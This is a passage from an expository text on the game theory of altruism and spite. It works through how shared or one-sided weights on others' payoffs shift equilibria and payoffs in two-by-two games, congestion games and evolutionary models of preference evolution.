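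Shared altruism can also lower the total payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the players fail to coordinate. With payoffs (T, R, P, S) = (5, 4, 3, 0), two selfish players defect and get 6 in total. When both have altruism λ = 1/2, each wants to match the other's action. If one expects cooperation and the other expects defection, the first cooperates and gets 0 while the second defects and gets 5, for a total of 5.

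*The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) describes a related problem, an "altruism tax," in which people who design institutions can achieve fewer social goals when participants reason as altruists.

### When there is only one equilibrium

Corts also finds that partial altruism can lower the total payoff without a coordination problem. In a two-by-two game with pure equilibria, this can happen only if the game is asymmetric. In a symmetric game, the total at the best pure equilibrium never falls as the players' shared weight rises from 0 to 1. Extra altruism makes a player leave an equilibrium only if the move raises the total, and in a symmetric game the other player's response doesn't undo the gain.

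It can do so in an asymmetric game such as this one:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 6, 6 | −1, 0 |
| **Down** | 5, 9 | −2, 13 |

Up is dominant for a selfish player 1, and a selfish player 2 replies with Left, so each gets 6. Now suppose each player gives the other's payoff a weight of 1/2. Against Left, switching from Up to Down lowers player 1's payoff by only 1 and raises player 2's by 3, so player 1 plays Down. Switching from Left to Right then raises player 2's payoff by 4 and lowers player 1's by 7. Player 2 counts that loss as 3.5 and switches. Player 1 ends up with −2 and player 2 with 13.

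| Shared weight | Pure equilibria | Total material payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/13 | Up, Left | 12 |
| 1/13 to 1/3 | Up, Left; Down, Right | 12; 11 |
| 1/3 to 4/7 | Down, Right | 11 |
| 4/7 to 1 | Down, Left | 14 |

Between 1/3 and 4/7, player 1 is altruistic enough to make the sacrifice, but player 2 still takes advantage of it. Above 4/7, player 2 is altruistic enough to stop, and the total reaches its maximum of 14. Baumann's result implies that under full altruism, the outcome with the highest total is always an equilibrium, but this example shows that the total need not rise steadily as altruism increases.

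Player 1 lost 8 in this example, but player 2 gained 7. They could not both have lost if the original equilibrium had disappeared. Suppose that raising the shared weight to some λ between 0 and 1 makes player 1 abandon a pure equilibrium. Player 1's switch must raise player 2's payoff by some amount e and lower player 1's own payoff by less than λe. Player 2 weights player 1's loss by λ, so it counts for less than λ²e, which is no more than e. Player 2 therefore likes the switch.

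Player 2 could therefore keep the old action and get a transformed payoff at least as high as before, whatever player 1 does. So player 2's transformed payoff in any new equilibrium must be at least as high as in the old one, which would be impossible if both players' material payoffs had fallen.

So when selfish players start at a pure equilibrium of a two-by-two game, shared altruism can hurt both of them only if that equilibrium still exists and they fail to play it, as happens with the students.

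Games without a pure equilibrium need a separate calculation. In the inspection game from the previous section, suppose the employer and the worker put the same weight on each other's payoff. If that weight is below 1/4, their payoffs total 2, the same as when both are selfish. The employer inspects a kinder worker less often, a kinder employer lets the worker shirk more, and the effects on the total cancel. The split does change. At a weight of 1/8, the worker gets about 1.12 and the employer about 0.88, whereas each gets 1 when both are selfish. Above 1/4, the worker always works and the employer never inspects, so the total rises to 3.

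### Spite that removes a bad equilibrium

Just as altruism can create a bad equilibrium, spite can remove one, for example when a lone studier in the students' game gets −1 instead of 2.

| Two students, second version | Student 2 studies | Student 2 doesn't study |
|---|---|---|
| **Student 1 studies** | 2, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **Student 1 doesn't study** | −4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Selfish students now have two pure equilibria: both study and get 2 each, or both stay idle and get 0 each. If one idle student starts to study alone, that student loses 1 and the other loses 4, a change the first student values at −1 − 4λ. If λ is below −1/4, this value is positive, so the student accepts the loss to hurt the other. Studying is then dominant, and two mildly spiteful students each get 2.

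Spite helps these students only if they would otherwise have stayed idle. The argument about disappearing equilibria also applies here, with selfishness as the higher weight. If a pure equilibrium between spiteful players is better for both than what selfish players get, it must also be an equilibrium for selfish players, so shared spite can only steer the players to an outcome that was already an equilibrium.

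### Stable and unstable equilibria

The economist Igal Milchtaich has studied how the equilibrium moves as a shared weight changes gradually. The main papers are *Comparative statics of games between relatives* (2006), which treats the weight as biological relatedness, and *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, which extends the results to other games. In both, the effect of this change on material payoffs depends on whether the equilibrium is stable.

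Let g(x, y) be the payoff from using strategy x, pure or mixed, against strategy y. Suppose almost everyone in a population uses y, and a small group uses a different strategy x. Strategy y is *evolutionarily stable* if, for every such x, the group does worse than everyone else when it is small enough. At a mixed equilibrium that uses every action, all strategies do equally well against y, so stability depends on payoffs against x. The equilibrium is stable if g(y, x) > g(x, x) for every x other than y, meaning that y does better against x than x does against itself. If the inequality is reversed for every such x, Milchtaich calls y "definitely unstable".

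Milchtaich proves that, in a symmetric game where the equilibrium strategy changes continuously as the shared weight rises, both players' material payoffs rise if the strategy stays stable and fall if it stays definitely unstable. In the unstable case, lowering the weight, even to the point of spite, raises both payoffs.

To see why, we can draw a curve for any symmetric two-by-two game whose height changes in line with the players' incentives as both change their probability of cooperating. The curve plots a function called a *potential*. Stable strategies are at the tops of hills, and definitely unstable ones are at the bottoms of valleys. Raising the weight adds more of the total payoff to the curve, which tilts it upwards towards higher totals. This tilt moves the top of a hill towards the raised side and the bottom of a valley away from it. *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games*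 (Milchtaich, 2023) extends the idea of a potential to games that don't have an ordinary one.

The proof for two players needs only a little algebra. Let y be the equilibrium strategy at weight λ, and x the one at a slightly higher weight λ′. Define two quantities:

V = g(x, x) − g(y, y), the change in each player's material payoff when both switch from y to x, and

M = g(x, y) − g(y, x), the lead that an x player has over a y player when they meet.

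Suppose the players switch from y to x one after the other. Adding up what each gains from their own switch in the transformed game gives

(1 + λ)V + (1 − λ)M.

If y is stable at λ, this sum is negative. If x is stable at λ′, switching back to y must be unattractive, so (1 + λ′)V + (1 − λ′)M is positive. Raising the weight from λ to λ′ increases the sum by (λ′ − λ)(V − M), so V is greater than M. If V were zero or negative, M would also be negative, and the second sum couldn't be positive. So V is positive, and both players gain from the higher weight. If both strategies are definitely unstable, all the signs reverse and both players lose.

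### The test for two-by-two games

In a symmetric two-by-two game, the sign of R + P − T − S determines whether altruism raises or lowers the payoff at a mixed equilibrium. If R + P < T + S, the actions are strategic substitutes, the mixed equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, and altruism raises its payoff. If R + P > T + S, the actions are strategic complements, the mixed equilibrium is definitely unstable, and altruism lowers its payoff.

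Games A and B fall on opposite sides of this line. If both players cooperate with probability p, each gets an average of

P + (T + S − 2P)p + (R + P − T − S)p²,

which is 1 + 3p − p² in Game A and 2 + p + p² in Game B. Inserting the mixing probabilities from the previous section gives the payoffs in this table.

| Shared weight | Game A: chance of cooperating | Game A: average payoff | Game B: chance of cooperating | Game B: average payoff |
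|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 2.10 | 0.57 | 2.90 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 2.56 | 0.33 | 2.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 2.86 | 0.13 | 2.14 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Even in Game B, the mixed equilibrium never gives either player less than the 2 that each would get if both were selfish. The players do worse only in comparison with players who are altruistic but less so.

Milchtaich has another test for stability, which links the weight back to relatedness. In this test, a player deviates slightly from the equilibrium, and the opponent copies the deviation with probability λ. For positive weights, the equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if every such deviation lowers the player's *material* payoff. At λ = 1/2, changing the probability of cooperating by a small amount δ lowers the payoff by δ²/2 in Game A and raises it by δ²/2 in Game B.

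Chicken and Battle of the Sexes (with actions called "insist" and "give way") are games of strategic substitutes, so altruism helps in their mixed equilibria. In the Chicken game with payoffs (4, 3, 0, 1), each driver's average payoff is 0 when the weight is −1/4, 2 when it is 0, and 3 when it is 1/2.

The Stag Hunt is a game of complements, and there the formula appears to favour spite. With payoffs (3, 4, 2, 0), two selfish hunters get about 2.67 each in the mixed equilibrium. At a weight of −1/10 they get 3.04, because each hunts stag with probability 7/9 instead of 2/3.

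But those probabilities are tipping points. If 70% of a population currently hunts stag, selfish hunters would all end up hunting stag and getting 4, while spiteful hunters would all end up hunting hare and getting 2, because 70% is below their tipping point. Spite raises the payoff at the tipping point by raising the share of stag hunters needed to reach it.

Milchtaich finds the same pattern in a market with two firms that each choose how much to produce. For one demand curve, selfish firms have a stable equilibrium with low output and high profits, and an unstable one with high output and low profits. Mild mutual spite makes each firm want to produce more at any given output by its rival, but it lowers output and raises profits at the unstable equilibrium. It lowers profits at the stable one. If total revenue is a concave function of total output, meaning that each extra unit adds less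 revenue than the one before, mutual spite can't raise the firms' equilibrium profits.

### How likely are the harmful equilibria?

In the 2006 paper, Milchtaich concludes that relatedness is unlikely to harm both relatives in nature, because evolution should eliminate unstable strategies. This seems right for the mixed equilibria of two-by-two games. Players in Game B are very unlikely to stay at the one equilibrium where altruism hurts them.

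But the reply doesn't work against Corts's examples. When λ is above 1/2, "neither studies" is a *strict* equilibrium, meaning that a student who switches alone is worse off in the transformed game. Strict equilibria are evolutionarily stable, so a small group of studious altruists would not upset this one. Milchtaich's theorem applies to a single equilibrium as it moves continuously, so it doesn't rule out the students' loss, which would come from a jump from one stable equilibrium to another. The students would end up there if they merely had pessimistic expectations about each other, and nothing in the game corrects those expectations.

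For a similar reason, the theorem doesn't apply to the game whose total fell from 12 to 11. Each of its equilibria in the table is strict inside its range of weights, but the players switch abruptly from one to another as the weights change. Milchtaich has a version of the theorem for asymmetric games, although the published statement reverses the directions and only the proof has them right. This version doesn't apply to two-by-two games in which the players have separate roles, because the stable equilibria of such games are always pure and so can't move gradually.

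With three actions, altruism can hurt both players even if the game has only one equilibrium and a population would reach it. Milchtaich's *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* gives a version of rock, scissors, paper with unequal stakes. The table shows the row player's payoff.

| | Against rock | Against scissors | Against paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 0 | 4 |
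| **Paper** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

When a player beats rock with paper, that player gains 1 and the other loses 4, compared with a tie at rock. Even a mild altruist is reluctant to do this, which makes rock safer to play. As the weight rises, both players choose rock more often, and they tie at 0 more often.

| Shared weight | Chance of playing rock | Each player's average material payoff |
|---|---|---|
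| −1/2 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| approaching 1/4 | approaching 1 | approaching 0 |

So two spiteful players do better than two selfish ones, who do better than two mild altruists. None of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable, but they can be stable in a weaker sense under the *replicator dynamics*, where each action becomes more common at a rate that depends on how far its payoff exceeds the average. In games like this one, where ties give a payoff of zero, a population that starts with some of each action converges to the mixed equilibrium if the equilibrium payoff is positive. In the transformed game, that payoff is positive for every weight below 1/4 in the table.

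Whether stability protects altruists therefore depends on how people adjust their behaviour. Milchtaich acknowledges this and gives a similar example in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*. The problem doesn't arise in symmetric two-by-two games, because the two kinds of stability agree there.

### Altruists in a larger population

In a large population, altruists may face the students' problem among themselves. In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) study populations where some members are selfish and the rest choose whichever action raises the average payoff, which amounts to λ = 1. They compare the worst equilibrium of the mixed population with the best equilibrium of an entirely selfish one.

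They prove that altruists can do harm by this measure only if the average payoff is a convex function (one that curves upwards) of the share who cooperate. This requires R + P ≥ T + S, which is also the test for strategic complements, apart from the borderline case. When the actions are strategic substitutes, altruists can only help. With payoffs (6, 3, 2, 1), for example, the average rises from 2 to 3.125 as the share of altruists grows from zero to three quarters.

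Complements alone don't make shared altruism harmful. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, harm also requires T + S < 2P, so that a little cooperation lowers the average payoff, and enough altruists to reach the low point of the curve. Game B doesn't meet the first condition because its average payoff rises with every extra cooperator.

Hill and colleagues' example of harm is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs (T, R, P, S) = (22, 21, 20, 1). Selfish players all defect and get 20. A lone cooperator loses 19 and gains the others very little, so the average payoff falls at first as people start to cooperate. It reaches its lowest point, about 16, when 47% cooperate. At that point an altruist is indifferent between the two actions, because a small change in the cooperation rate barely changes the average. If at least 47% of the population are altruists, this cooperation rate is an equilibrium, with an average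 payoff 20% lower than in the selfish one.

An equilibrium at the bottom of a valley is unstable, because if slightly more people cooperated, every altruist would want to cooperate. This example alone would therefore be open to Milchtaich's objection. But the outcome where every altruist cooperates can be harmful too. Suppose 60% of the population are altruists who all cooperate, while the selfish 40% defect. The altruists get 13 each and the selfish get 21.2, for an average of about 16.3. No altruist wants to defect, because with 60% already cooperating, one more defector would lower the average. Yet the altruists would all do better if they defected together, which would bring everyone back to 20.

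This equilibrium is stable, and it remains worse than universal selfishness until about 94% of the population are altruists. If everyone is an altruist and cooperates, each person gets 21. So in this game, a large minority of selfish people can turn a small gain from altruism into a substantial loss.

Altruism can also do harm in traffic. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies road networks shared by selfish drivers and complete altruists, such as self-driving cars programmed to reduce congestion. In the class of networks it covers, altruists can do the most harm when they make up exactly half of the traffic, and the possible harm shrinks to zero as their share approaches 0% or 100%.

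Altruism can also be harmful when everyone has the same weight. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) derives limits on how inefficient equilibria can be. In congestion games where each player must send all their traffic by one route and delays rise linearly with traffic, the worst equilibrium can cost

(5 + 4λ)/(2 + λ)

times as much as the best arrangement. The ratio rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for full altruists. Milchtaich illustrates it with three shippers who all use long routes when short ones would cost less in total. A sufficiently selfish shipper would switch to a short route. An altruistic one stays put, because switching alone would slow down the others.

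This result depends on the type of game. The same 2011 paper finds a limit that falls as altruism increases for a class of simpler congestion games, in which each player chooses one resource from the same set. Milchtaich shows that if the shippers can divide their cargo among several routes, there is only one equilibrium at each weight from −1 up to, but not including, 1, and more altruism never raises its total cost.

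## What happens when the players' weights differ or are hidden?

Equal weights keep the arithmetic simple, but players' weights often differ. In the Chicken game with payoffs (T, R, P, S) = (4, 3, 0, 1), suppose driver 1 has a weight below −1/4 and driver 2 is selfish. Driver 1 drives straight whatever driver 2 does. If driver 2 knows this, driver 2 swerves, because swerving earns 1 and crashing earns 0, and driver 1 gets 4.

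Two selfish drivers also have this equilibrium, but they have another in which driver 1 swerves instead, and a mixed one that gives each driver an average payoff of 2. Driver 1's spite leaves only the equilibrium that is best for him. If driver 2 is equally spiteful, this advantage disappears because both hold straight and get 0.

### One-sided altruism and spite

One-sided altruism can also be beneficial. In a Stag Hunt with payoffs (3, 4, 1, 0), a hunter with a weight above 1/2 hunts stag even if the partner hunts hare. A selfish partner who knows this also hunts stag, and each gets 4. One altruist is therefore enough to remove the worse equilibrium, in which both hunt hare. A spiteful hunter with a weight below −1/4 hunts hare even if the partner hunts stag, which removes the equilibrium in which both hunt stag.

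When an altruist with a weight above 1/4 plays a selfish player in Game A, the selfish player defects and the altruist cooperates. The altruist gets a material payoff of 0 and the selfish player gets 5, whereas two selfish players would get 1 each. The altruist still prefers this outcome to mutual defection.

The next table lists weights that give a player a dominant action.

| Game | Weight | Dominant action | Payoffs to this player and a selfish opponent | Payoffs to two such players |
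|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken (4, 3, 0, 1) | below −1/4 | defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken (4, 3, 0, 1) | above 1/2 | cooperate | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Stag Hunt (3, 4, 1, 0) | below −1/4 | defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt (3, 4, 1, 0) | above 1/2 | cooperate | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Game A (5, 3, 1, 0) | above 2/3 | cooperate | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Game B (5, 4, 2, 0) | above 2/3 | cooperate | 0, 5 | 4, 4 |

These weights work as *commitments*. A driver who visibly locked the steering wheel would get the same result as the spiteful driver, because in both cases the opponent knows the driver won't swerve. A commitment helps only if it changes what the opponent does. An opponent with a dominant action will play it regardless, so the selfish best reply gives the player the highest material payoff available. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, therefore, no weight gives a player a higher material payoff than selfishness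 does against a selfish opponent.

In the example from Fasoulakis and colleagues, by contrast, player 2's altruism made player 1 switch from Bottom to Top. That raised player 2's own material payoff from 1 to 2.

Commitment also has value in mixed equilibria, where a player's weight changes the other player's probabilities. In the inspection game, suppose the employer is selfish and the worker puts a weight of 1/8 on the employer's payoff. The employer then inspects less often than with a selfish worker, but the worker shirks just as often as a selfish one would. The worker's average payoff therefore rises from 1 to about 1.11, while the employer still gets 1.

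### Every pairing in Games A and B

When both players have nonzero weights, the result depends on which side of each threshold their weights fall. Games A and B have the same thresholds, 1/4 and 2/3, so one table can show player 1's material payoff for every pairing. Where two numbers appear, there are two pure equilibria.

| Player 1's weight | Game A: player 2 below 1/4 | Game A: 1/4 to 2/3 | Game A: above 2/3 | Game B: player 2 below 1/4 | Game B: 1/4 to 2/3 | Game B: above 2/3 |
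|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1/4 to 2/3 | 0 | 0 or 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 or 4 | 4 |
| above 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In Game A, a player with a weight below 1/4 (the top row) earns at least as much as a player with any other weight, whoever the opponent is. Moderate altruists cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators, so selfish opponents do better against them than generous ones do.

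In Game B, the moderate altruists match the other player's action. They lose nothing to selfish players, cooperate with strong altruists, and may cooperate with each other. A selfish player does better than a moderate altruist only against a strong altruist, earning 5 instead of 4.

### Which weights would spread?

Economists use the *indirect evolutionary approach* to study which weights would become common if natural selection or imitation favoured people with high material payoffs. People's preferences determine how they play, and the resulting material payoffs determine which preferences survive.

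The 2025 paper *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* applies this approach to two-by-two games. Its simulations start with 10,000 selfish players who can see each other's weights. About one offspring in a thousand gets a random weight instead of its parent's. The paper uses the averaging form of the model, so weights range from zero to infinity and players cannot be spiteful.

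As the table suggests, selfish players take over in Game A. In games like B, the population cycles. Moderate altruists spread among selfish players because they do as well against selfish players as selfish players do, and better against each other. Strong altruists then spread among the moderate ones. The model's players use the mixed equilibrium whenever there is one, so two moderate altruists sometimes defect on each other, while a strong altruist always gets 4 against either kind of altruist. Once strong altruists are common, selfish players can exploit them and the cycle starts again. Placing the players on a grid weakens the cycle and leaves fewer defectors, but otherwise makes little difference.

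The mixed equilibrium explains why the simulated players in Chicken evolved to be just altruistic enough to always swerve. With payoffs (4, 3, 0, 1), a driver whose weight is below 1/2 gains by being slightly more altruistic, because the opponent then swerves more often. Above 1/2, less altruistic opponents take advantage of the driver.

This result depends on ruling out spite. A driver with a weight below −1/4 would get 4 against each of these altruists, who get only 3 against each other, and would therefore spread. Suppose a share s of a population is spiteful in this way, the rest are selfish, and selfish drivers average 2 against each other. A spiteful driver then averages 4(1 − s) and a selfish one averages s + 2(1 − s). These are equal when s = 2/3, and everyone then averages 4/3, a third less than if all were selfish.

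The paper also finds that altruists take over in the Stag Hunt. This result again depends partly on the mixed equilibrium. With payoffs (3, 4, 1, 0), two selfish hunters who mix average only 2, so an altruist who makes every partner hunt stag has a large advantage. If selfish hunters already hunted stag together, they would also get 4, and altruism would bring no benefit.

The abstract states that rational altruists "naturally solve all the known strategic problems" of two-by-two games. That is too strong, because in the paper's own simulations the players end up defecting in every Prisoner's Dilemma in which the actions are strategic substitutes.

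### When players can adjust their actions a little

Most earlier work on the evolution of weights studies games in which each player chooses a number, such as an amount of effort, instead of one of two actions. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, compared the success of players with different preferences and found that the outcome depends on whether their actions are strategic complements or substitutes. Their best-known model, published in 1998, gives player 1 a material payoff of

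x(κy + m − x),

where x is player 1's action, y is player 2's, and m is a positive constant. Player 2's payoff has the same form with x and y swapped. The number κ (kappa) determines how each player's action affects the other. If it is positive, a higher action helps the other player and makes the other want to raise their own action too. If it is negative, a higher action hurts the other player and makes the other want to cut back.

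Both players know each other's weights and play the Nash equilibrium of the transformed game. Bester and Güth showed that altruism is evolutionarily stable when κ is positive. Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, extended the analysis and found that spite is stable for a large set of parameters. In this game, the stable weight is

λ = κ/(2 − κ).

A short argument explains the formula. Suppose player 1 raises x by one small unit. This costs player 1 some amount c directly and gives player 2 some amount e, which may be negative. Player 2 responds by changing y by r units. In a symmetric game where both players are doing the same thing, those r units give player 1 r × e in return. Player 1's material payoff is therefore highest where c = re. But a player with weight λ stops where c = λe. The weight that earns the most is thus

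λ = r,

the amount by which the other player responds to one extra unit. If the other player responds in kind, altruism pays. If the other player moves in the opposite direction, spite pays.

In the model above, a player with weight λ changes their action by κ(1 + λ)/2 for each unit change in the other player's action. Setting this equal to λ gives the stable weight, λ = κ/(2 − κ). This is 1/3 when κ = 1/2 and −1/5 when κ = −1/2. The next table shows the material payoffs when m = 10.

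| Players | κ = 1/2 | κ = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 44.44, 44.44 | 16.00, 16.00 |
| Player 1 has the stable weight, player 2 is selfish | 44.63, 46.49 | 16.07, 15.58 |
| Both have the stable weight | 46.88, 46.88 | 15.63, 15.63 |

In the left-hand column, the first altruist gains slightly, though the selfish partner gains more. Selection favors the altruist because it does better than a selfish player would in the same position. Once everyone is altruistic, everyone is better off, though still short of the 50 that two full altruists would get. In the right-hand column, the choice between selfishness and spite is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player gains from being spiteful whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had stayed selfish.

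Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, argue that commitment can explain much of human morality, as well as anger and vengefulness, without repeated meetings or a structured population. In Bester and Güth's model, whether an action helps the other player is tied to how the other player responds to it. Two examples in the paper's appendix help separate these. In both examples, a player's effort always helps the other.

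In the first example, player 1's payoff is 4√(xy) − x², so each player's effort makes the other's more productive. Two selfish players get 3 each. The stable weight is 1/3. A player with this weight gets 3.08 against a selfish partner, and two players with this weight get 3.56 each.

In the second, the payoff is 8√(x + y) − √2x². The players' efforts go into a common pool with diminishing returns, so one player's effort replaces the other's. The stable weight is −1/5. A spiteful player contributes less, which leads a selfish partner to contribute more. The spiteful player's payoff rises from 9.90 to 9.95, while the partner's falls to 9.41. If both are spiteful, each gets 9.45. So spite can evolve even in games where each player benefits from the other's effort, if the efforts are strategic substitutes.

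Unlike in the pure equilibria of two-by-two games, even a tiny weight matters here, because the other player can respond by a tiny amount.

### Players who ignore other people's weights

All these models assume that people respond to each other's preferences. In the game with κ = −1/2, two selfish players each choose an action of 4. A spiteful player chooses more and gains because a selfish opponent responds by choosing less. But against an opponent who chose 4 no matter whom they faced, the spiteful player would choose 4.2 and get 15.96, less than the 16 a selfish player would get.

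DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton's *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* adds players who always take the same action to Bester and Güth's model. The rational players still have a visible weight and respond to whoever they meet. Altruists are then no longer the only stable outcome. With κ = 1/2 and m = 10, for instance, altruists with a weight of 1/3 all choose 7.5 when they meet. A player who always chooses 7.5 does equally well among them, so such players can spread by chance. A population that always plays the selfish equilibrium is as resistant to invasion as the altruists are. Neither population is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, because each has rivals that do just as well.

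DiGiovanni and colleagues then suppose that thinking lowers a player's payoff. A rational player has to work out a best reply to each opponent, whereas a stubborn one simply acts. In a single game, however small the reduction, the only evolutionarily stable strategy is to always play the selfish equilibrium action, which seems to leave no room for altruism or spite.

But people play many games, and a stubborn player needs a separate rule for each one, while a rational player can use the same weight in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten players facing two versions of Bester and Güth's game. They gave rational players a small fixed penalty, and penalized every player for each separate number in their strategy, whether an action or a weight. When the penalty per number was high enough, rational players with nonzero weights took over.

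The weight that evolved depended on the mix of games. When the players had almost no effect on each other in one game, the population became altruistic if the other game's κ was well above zero and spiteful if it was well below. If that κ was within about 0.1 of zero, the weight stayed near zero. An even mix of games with κ = 1/2 and κ = −1/2 produced some altruism. When one game had a weak positive κ of 0.05 and the other a strong negative κ of −0.75, spite evolved even if only about a tenth of the games were of the second kind.

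The weights that evolved gave the highest total payoff in the simulations when the population mostly played games with positive κ, or a fairly even mix of positive and negative κ, but nearly the lowest when nine games in ten had a negative κ.

These results show that weights can survive competition from fixed habits, but not that they are likely to. In most of the simulations, DiGiovanni and colleagues chose about the smallest charge per number that would reliably produce rational players, which was 100 or 200 times the fixed charge for rationality. They acknowledge that this may seem unrealistically large, but argue that a player incurs the charge for learning to reason only once, whereas the charges for learning separate habits and recognising when to use them keep adding up.

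Complexity costs also answer another objection to these models, known as the *secret handshake*. If evolution could produce any preferences at all, a mutant could invade any population with wasteful outcomes. It would copy the residents' behaviour when meeting one of them but cooperate fully with other mutants, so it would do as well as the residents in the first case and better in the second. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that such a mutant needs a more complicated strategy than either a stubborn or an ordinary rational player. They prove that, in a single game, this extra complexity cost keeps the mutants out of a population that always plays the selfish equilibrium. They conjecture that something similar holds across many games.

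They suggest that the same reasoning could apply to AI systems trained together by reinforcement learning, since training often favours simple strategies.

### Why it matters whether others can see the weight

A weight cannot work as a commitment if nobody can see it. In the population of altruists with κ = 1/2, each player chooses 7.5 and gets 46.88. If they can recognise a selfish newcomer, they choose a lower action against that person, who then gets only 46.49. If they can't, they keep choosing 7.5, and the newcomer can get 47.27 by choosing 6.875, so selfishness spreads. Possajennikov proves that only selfish preferences are evolutionarily stable in his model when players have incomplete information about each other.

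Akdeniz and van Veelen show the same reversal in their appendix for the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer offers a split of some money and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Suppose each responder has a minimum offer they will accept. If proposers can't see it, responders with lower minimums always do at least as well as those with higher ones, because rejecting an offer never earns more than accepting it, and offers shrink. If proposers can see it, proposers who match more of the minimums do better. As these proposers become common, responders gain by demanding more, and offers grow.

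In practice, people's reputations, words and actions partly reveal their weights. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend their assumption by citing results that players who meet repeatedly can, under some conditions, learn each other's preferences. But they add that players often have an incentive to mislead. A selfish player would want to seem altruistic in Game B and spiteful in Chicken. Repeated meetings also give even selfish players reasons to cooperate, which the one-shot models leave out.

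### Choosing without knowing the other player's weight

Now suppose that evolution has done its work, people's weights vary, and each player knows only their own. What matters to a player is how likely the other is to cooperate. If that probability is q, cooperating costs the player q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S) on average and gives the other player q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P). So the player cooperates if

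λ ≥ [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)].

This cutoff is (1 + q)/(4 − q) in Game A, as before, and (2 − q)/(3 + q) in Game B.

In equilibrium, q must equal the share of people whose weights are above the cutoff. The result is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, meaning that each player does their best given their own private information and the likely behaviour of everyone else. If weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share above a cutoff is 1 minus the cutoff. In Game A this gives

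q = 1 − (1 + q)/(4 − q),

or q² − 6q + 3 = 0, so q is about 0.55. Everyone with a weight above 0.45 cooperates. In Game B the equation is q² + q − 1 = 0, so about 62% cooperate, and the cutoff is 0.38.

As in Harsanyi's interpretation of mixed equilibria, no player needs to randomise. If weights in Game A lie in a narrow band around 1/2, the share of players who cooperate is close to 2/3, the probability of cooperating in the mixed equilibrium when both weights are known to be 1/2.

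Hiding the weights helps different players in the two games. The next table gives the average material payoffs of a selfish player and a full altruist when each meets a random member of this population.

| | Game A: weights visible | Game A: weights hidden | Game B: weights visible | Game B: weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish player (λ = 0) | 4.00 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 3.85 |
| Full altruist (λ = 1) | 1.00 | 1.65 | 3.00 | 2.47 |

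In Game A, visible weights leave the altruist even worse off, because moderate altruists defect against players they know will cooperate. In Game B, moderate altruists cooperate with those players, and visibility removes the selfish player's entire advantage. A reputation for kindness therefore helps a player when actions are strategic complements and hurts when they are strategic substitutes.

### Two equilibria with the same hidden weights

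If the weights in Game B are instead spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.6, the outcome depends on what players expect. If everyone expects nobody to cooperate, the cutoff is 2/3, above everyone's weight, so nobody cooperates. If everyone expects everybody to cooperate, the cutoff is 1/4, below everyone's weight, so everybody does. The same people, with correct beliefs about each other's weights, can therefore end up with 4 each from cooperating or 2 each from not cooperating.

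A third equilibrium lies between these two, with one third of people cooperating and a cutoff of 1/2. It is an unstable tipping point, like the mixed equilibrium of Game B with known weights. In Game A, the same range of weights gives only one equilibrium, with about 53% cooperating, because each person is less inclined to cooperate when they expect others to.

Hashidate proves more generally that if all weights lie between the two thresholds, there is only one symmetric equilibrium when greed (T − R) is at least as great as fear (P − S), but there can be several when fear is greater. In an example with payoffs (T, R, P, S) = (10, 5, 1, 0) and weights spread evenly from 1/9 to 1, about 57% of players cooperate in equilibrium. Players might not reach that rate, however. If everyone chose their best response to the previous round's cooperation rate, a rate that started at 50% would alternate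 between 50% and 64% forever.

The matching example with several equilibria has payoffs (2, 1, 0, −2) and weights from 1/3 to 1. Hashidate finds two equilibria, in which everyone cooperates or nobody does. The second is very fragile. If people expect a share q to cooperate, the share who do is 3q/(2 + q), which is greater than q whenever q is between 0 and 1. If people expect 1% to cooperate, about 1.5% do. Once they expect 1.5%, about 2.2% do, and eventually nearly everyone cooperates. The version of Game B above is a better illustration because both of its extreme equilibria survive small doubts about what others will do.

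Hashidate describes this as the first demonstration that private information about a purely distributional preference, one that depends only on who gets what, can by itself produce several self-fulfilling equilibria in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. But the equilibria don't come from the privacy, since two players in Game B who know that both their weights are 1/2 already have a cooperative equilibrium and an uncooperative one. Hiding the weights can even reduce the number of equilibria to one. When the hidden weights run from 0 to 1, a third of people cooperate whatever they expect and a quarter always defect, and in the only equilibrium 62% of people cooperate.

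*Private incentives in social dilemmas* (1988) took the same general approach earlier. It modelled contributions to public goods by altruists who don't know exactly how altruistic the others are, and solved the model as a Bayesian game.

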